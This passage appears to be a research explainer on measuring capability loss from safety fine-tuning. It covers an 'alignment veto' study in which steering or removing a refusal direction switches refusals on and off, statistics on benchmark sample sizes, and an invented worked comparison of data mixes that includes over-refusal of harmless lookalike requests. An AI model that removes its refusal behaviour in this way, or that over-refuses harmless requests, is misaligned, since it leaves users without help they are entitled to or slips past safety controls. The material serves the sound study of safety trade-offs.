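On 29 sensitive questions, the models scored an average of 0.718 when they refused and 0.690 when they answered. In 19 of 23 safety-trained models, the withheld answers were closer to the human data than the given answers. Zahraei and colleagues call this the alignment veto, meaning that the model forms a fairly accurate answer but safety training stops it from giving it. They also changed the strength of a direction in the model's internal state linked to refusing, which moved the refusal rate from 0% to 100%. When they removed the direction, the model gave the answer its probabilities had favored.

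The result has several limits. The withheld answers may have scored higher because the models refused easier questions. When the researchers widened the set to 222 sensitive questions, the difference in average scores disappeared. Relabeling the choices changes the probabilities for a single question, so only averages are meaningful. The researchers also trace the veto to preference training with DPO rather than to SFT. Their questions concern opinions, not facts or mathematics.

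The study therefore shows that a refusal is poor evidence of lost knowledge, but it does not show how much of any drop in MMLU score after supervised safety training comes from withheld answers. A similar method could help a developer find out, by comparing the model's probabilities for the four answer letters on each MMLU question, even if the model goes on to refuse. If Mistral's most probable letter were still right 57% of the time, its knowledge would have survived. A result near 25% would be harder to interpret, because a model that is about to refuse may give all four letters tiny, meaningless probabilities. The method also does not work for mathematics problems that need several steps of reasoning.

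### How many questions a test needs

Even with perfect scoring, a small test cannot detect a small loss. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample of all the questions it could have contained. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance deviation, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

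AIME24 has 30 questions, so a score of 40% has a standard error of about 9 points. Huang and colleagues measured a fall from 40% to 30% after SafeChain training, a difference of three questions that could be chance. The average loss over their three tests was 7.1 points, with a standard error of about 4.5 if the two models' results are independent, so it could also be chance. The 31-point loss after DirectRefusal is too large to be chance.

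Researchers often express the uncertainty in a score as an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed that such intervals are too narrow for small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from about 25% to 58% for a model that solves 12 of AIME24's 30 problems.

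Scores also vary because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports AIME24 scores from 18.3% to 36.7% for one small R1-distilled model under 16 random seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine reasoning models 20 times each on three mathematics tests and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on small tests. Running the same model on different hardware changed its AIME24 score by up to eight points. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* reports a standard deviation of only about one point on AIME24 with 32 answers per question. However many answers are sampled, AIME24 still has only 30 problems, which is a small sample of mathematics.

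Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions a comparison needs. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / δ²

where V is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on a question. With one answer per question, V is almost exactly the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. For two independent sets of results near 70%, V is about 0.42. Detecting a fall of two points then takes about 8,200 questions per model.

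Giving both models the same questions usually reduces this number, because they tend to get the same ones wrong. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that pairing roughly halves V on many tests. That would lower the requirement to about 4,100 questions. Two fine-tuned copies of one model may agree more often than a typical pair, so comparing them may require even fewer. Averaging several answers per question also reduces the number required. In Wang's example with HumanEval, the smallest significant difference was 11 points with neither pairing nor averaging, 8 points with either one, and 2 to 4 points with both.

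The table applies Miller's formula to common benchmarks, for a model that starts at 70% and gives one answer per question. The paired column uses Wang's rule of thumb. The AIME24 figures are rough because the formula works poorly with so few questions.

| Test | Questions | Smallest loss detectable, unpaired (points) | Smallest loss detectable, paired (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30 | 33 | 23 |
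| HumanEval | 164 | 14 | 10 |
| GPQA | 198 | 13 | 9 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 8 | 6 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 5 | 3.5 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Many reported losses from safety training are smaller than these thresholds. A study that finds no significant loss on GPQA, for instance, may easily have missed a loss of five points.

Running many tests increases the risk of a false alarm, where a test shows a loss that didn't happen. If a developer runs ten independent tests on a model that has lost no capability, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that corrects for this and calculates how many questions a comparison needs.

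These calculations don't cover variation between training runs. In *Refuse without Refusal*, two Qwen2.5 7B models, one trained on refusal statements and the other on rationales, scored 12.7 points apart on GSM8K. That gap is more than seven standard errors on the full test of 1,319 questions, so the choice of questions cannot explain it. Only repeated training runs could show whether the gap comes from the type of response used in training or from chance differences between runs.

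### A procedure for comparing mixes

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that comparisons should start from a specific capability goal, because the training settings are otherwise arbitrary and can determine the result. They show this with SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts LoRA updates to preserve safety. With ordinary LoRA, Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.5% on GSM8K and gave harmful responses to 6.9% of harmful prompts. The safest SafeLoRA version scored 49.7% and gave 2.5% harmful responses, while the most accurate one scored 67.8% and gave 3.2%. SafeLoRA therefore appears to lower accuracy by about 19 points if the developer chooses the safest version, but by less than one point if they choose the most accurate.

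Their experiments tuned models on harmless tasks and measured the effect on safety. In safety fine-tuning, a developer needs a safety target as well as a capability goal, because the model would often meet the capability goal best before any safety fine-tuning. A fair comparison of several mixes could then follow these steps.

1. Before training, write down which skills matter, the largest acceptable loss in each, and the targets for attack success and over-refusal.
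2. Vary one factor. To study the safety share, for example, replace general examples with safety examples and keep the total number of examples, the learning rate and the number of updates fixed.
3. Train a control in which equally many harmless examples, with answers about as long as the safe responses, replace the safety examples.
4. Train each mix with at least three random seeds and save the model at regular intervals.
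5. Give every saved model the same test questions, and report refusals, format errors and cut-off responses separately from wrong answers.
6. Compare capability after equal training, and again between models that are equally safe.
7. Calculate an interval for each paired difference. Accept a mix only if the whole interval lies within the acceptable loss.

In step 6, comparing models after the same number of updates shows how the data affect training. Comparing them at the same attack success rate shows how much capability the developer gives up to reach the required level of safety, which is usually what matters when choosing a mix.

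Step 7 is stricter than looking for a significant loss, because a small, noisy test rarely detects one and almost any mix would pass. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this stricter kind of test, in which researchers fix the acceptable difference in advance. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. This check is worth copying because the paper cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

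Safety also needs more than one test. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the model was safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

### Four invented mixes

The following data mixes and their results are invented. Suppose a developer has a chat model that solves 70.0% of 5,000 mathematics problems. She wants it to answer no more than 5% of disguised harmful requests, refuse no more than 10% of harmless requests that look harmful, and lose no more than two percentage points in mathematics.

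Each mix has 10,000 examples, including 1,000 benign lookalikes. The number of safety examples varies, and general data make up the rest. Each run lasts two epochs with batches of 32, which is 625 updates. The control is mix B with its 500 safety examples replaced by 500 harmless requests with short answers. The table gives averages over three training runs, first after all 625 updates and then at the point where attack success first reached 5%. All results except the update counts are percentages.

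| Mix | Safety examples | Attack success, full run | Mathematics, full run | Updates to reach 5% | Mathematics at 5% | No usable answer in mathematics at 5% | Lookalikes refused at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | 38 | 69.3 | never | – | – | – |
| A | 250 | 11 | 69.2 | never | – | – | – |
| B | 500 | 5 | 68.4 | 625 | 68.4 | 0.7 | 6 |
| C | 1,000 | 3 | 67.6 | 250 | 69.3 | 0.6 | 7 |
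| D | 3,000 | 1 | 60.1 | 100 | 65.2 | 6.3 | 24 |

Mix A preserves the mathematics score best but never makes the model safe enough. Mix D makes the model safe fastest but causes it to refuse far too many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. At 5% attack success, Mix D's mathematics score has fallen by nearly five points, but 6.3% of the responses contain no usable answer. Accuracy on the rest is 69.6% (65.2/93.7), so the model may have lost little mathematical ability. The developer would still reject Mix D, because users can't benefit from that ability when the model doesn't give a usable answer.

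After the full run, mix B scores higher in mathematics than mix C. When the two are compared at the same level of safety, C scores higher, because it reaches the safety target after 250 updates and B takes all 625. The control lost 0.7 points over the same 625 updates, so the safety examples account for only about 0.9 of the 1.6 points that B lost.

The developer still has to check whether these small differences could be due to chance. Suppose each tuned model and the original get different results on 8% of the problems. The standard error of the paired difference is then √(0.08/5,000), or 0.4 points, and the 95% interval is about ±0.8 points. C's measured loss of 0.7 points could therefore be anything from a loss of 1.5 to a gain of 0.1, so C stays within the limit. B's loss could be as large as 2.4 points, so B fails even though its average is acceptable. If C's three training runs lost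 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 points, its result also doesn't depend on one lucky run.

She should therefore choose mix C and stop after 250 updates. The saved model comes from the middle of a longer run, so she should repeat the training with a learning-rate schedule that ends at 250 updates. She should then test the resulting model on new mathematics problems and new harmful requests, because she chose from many models and the good scores of the one she picked may be partly due to chance.
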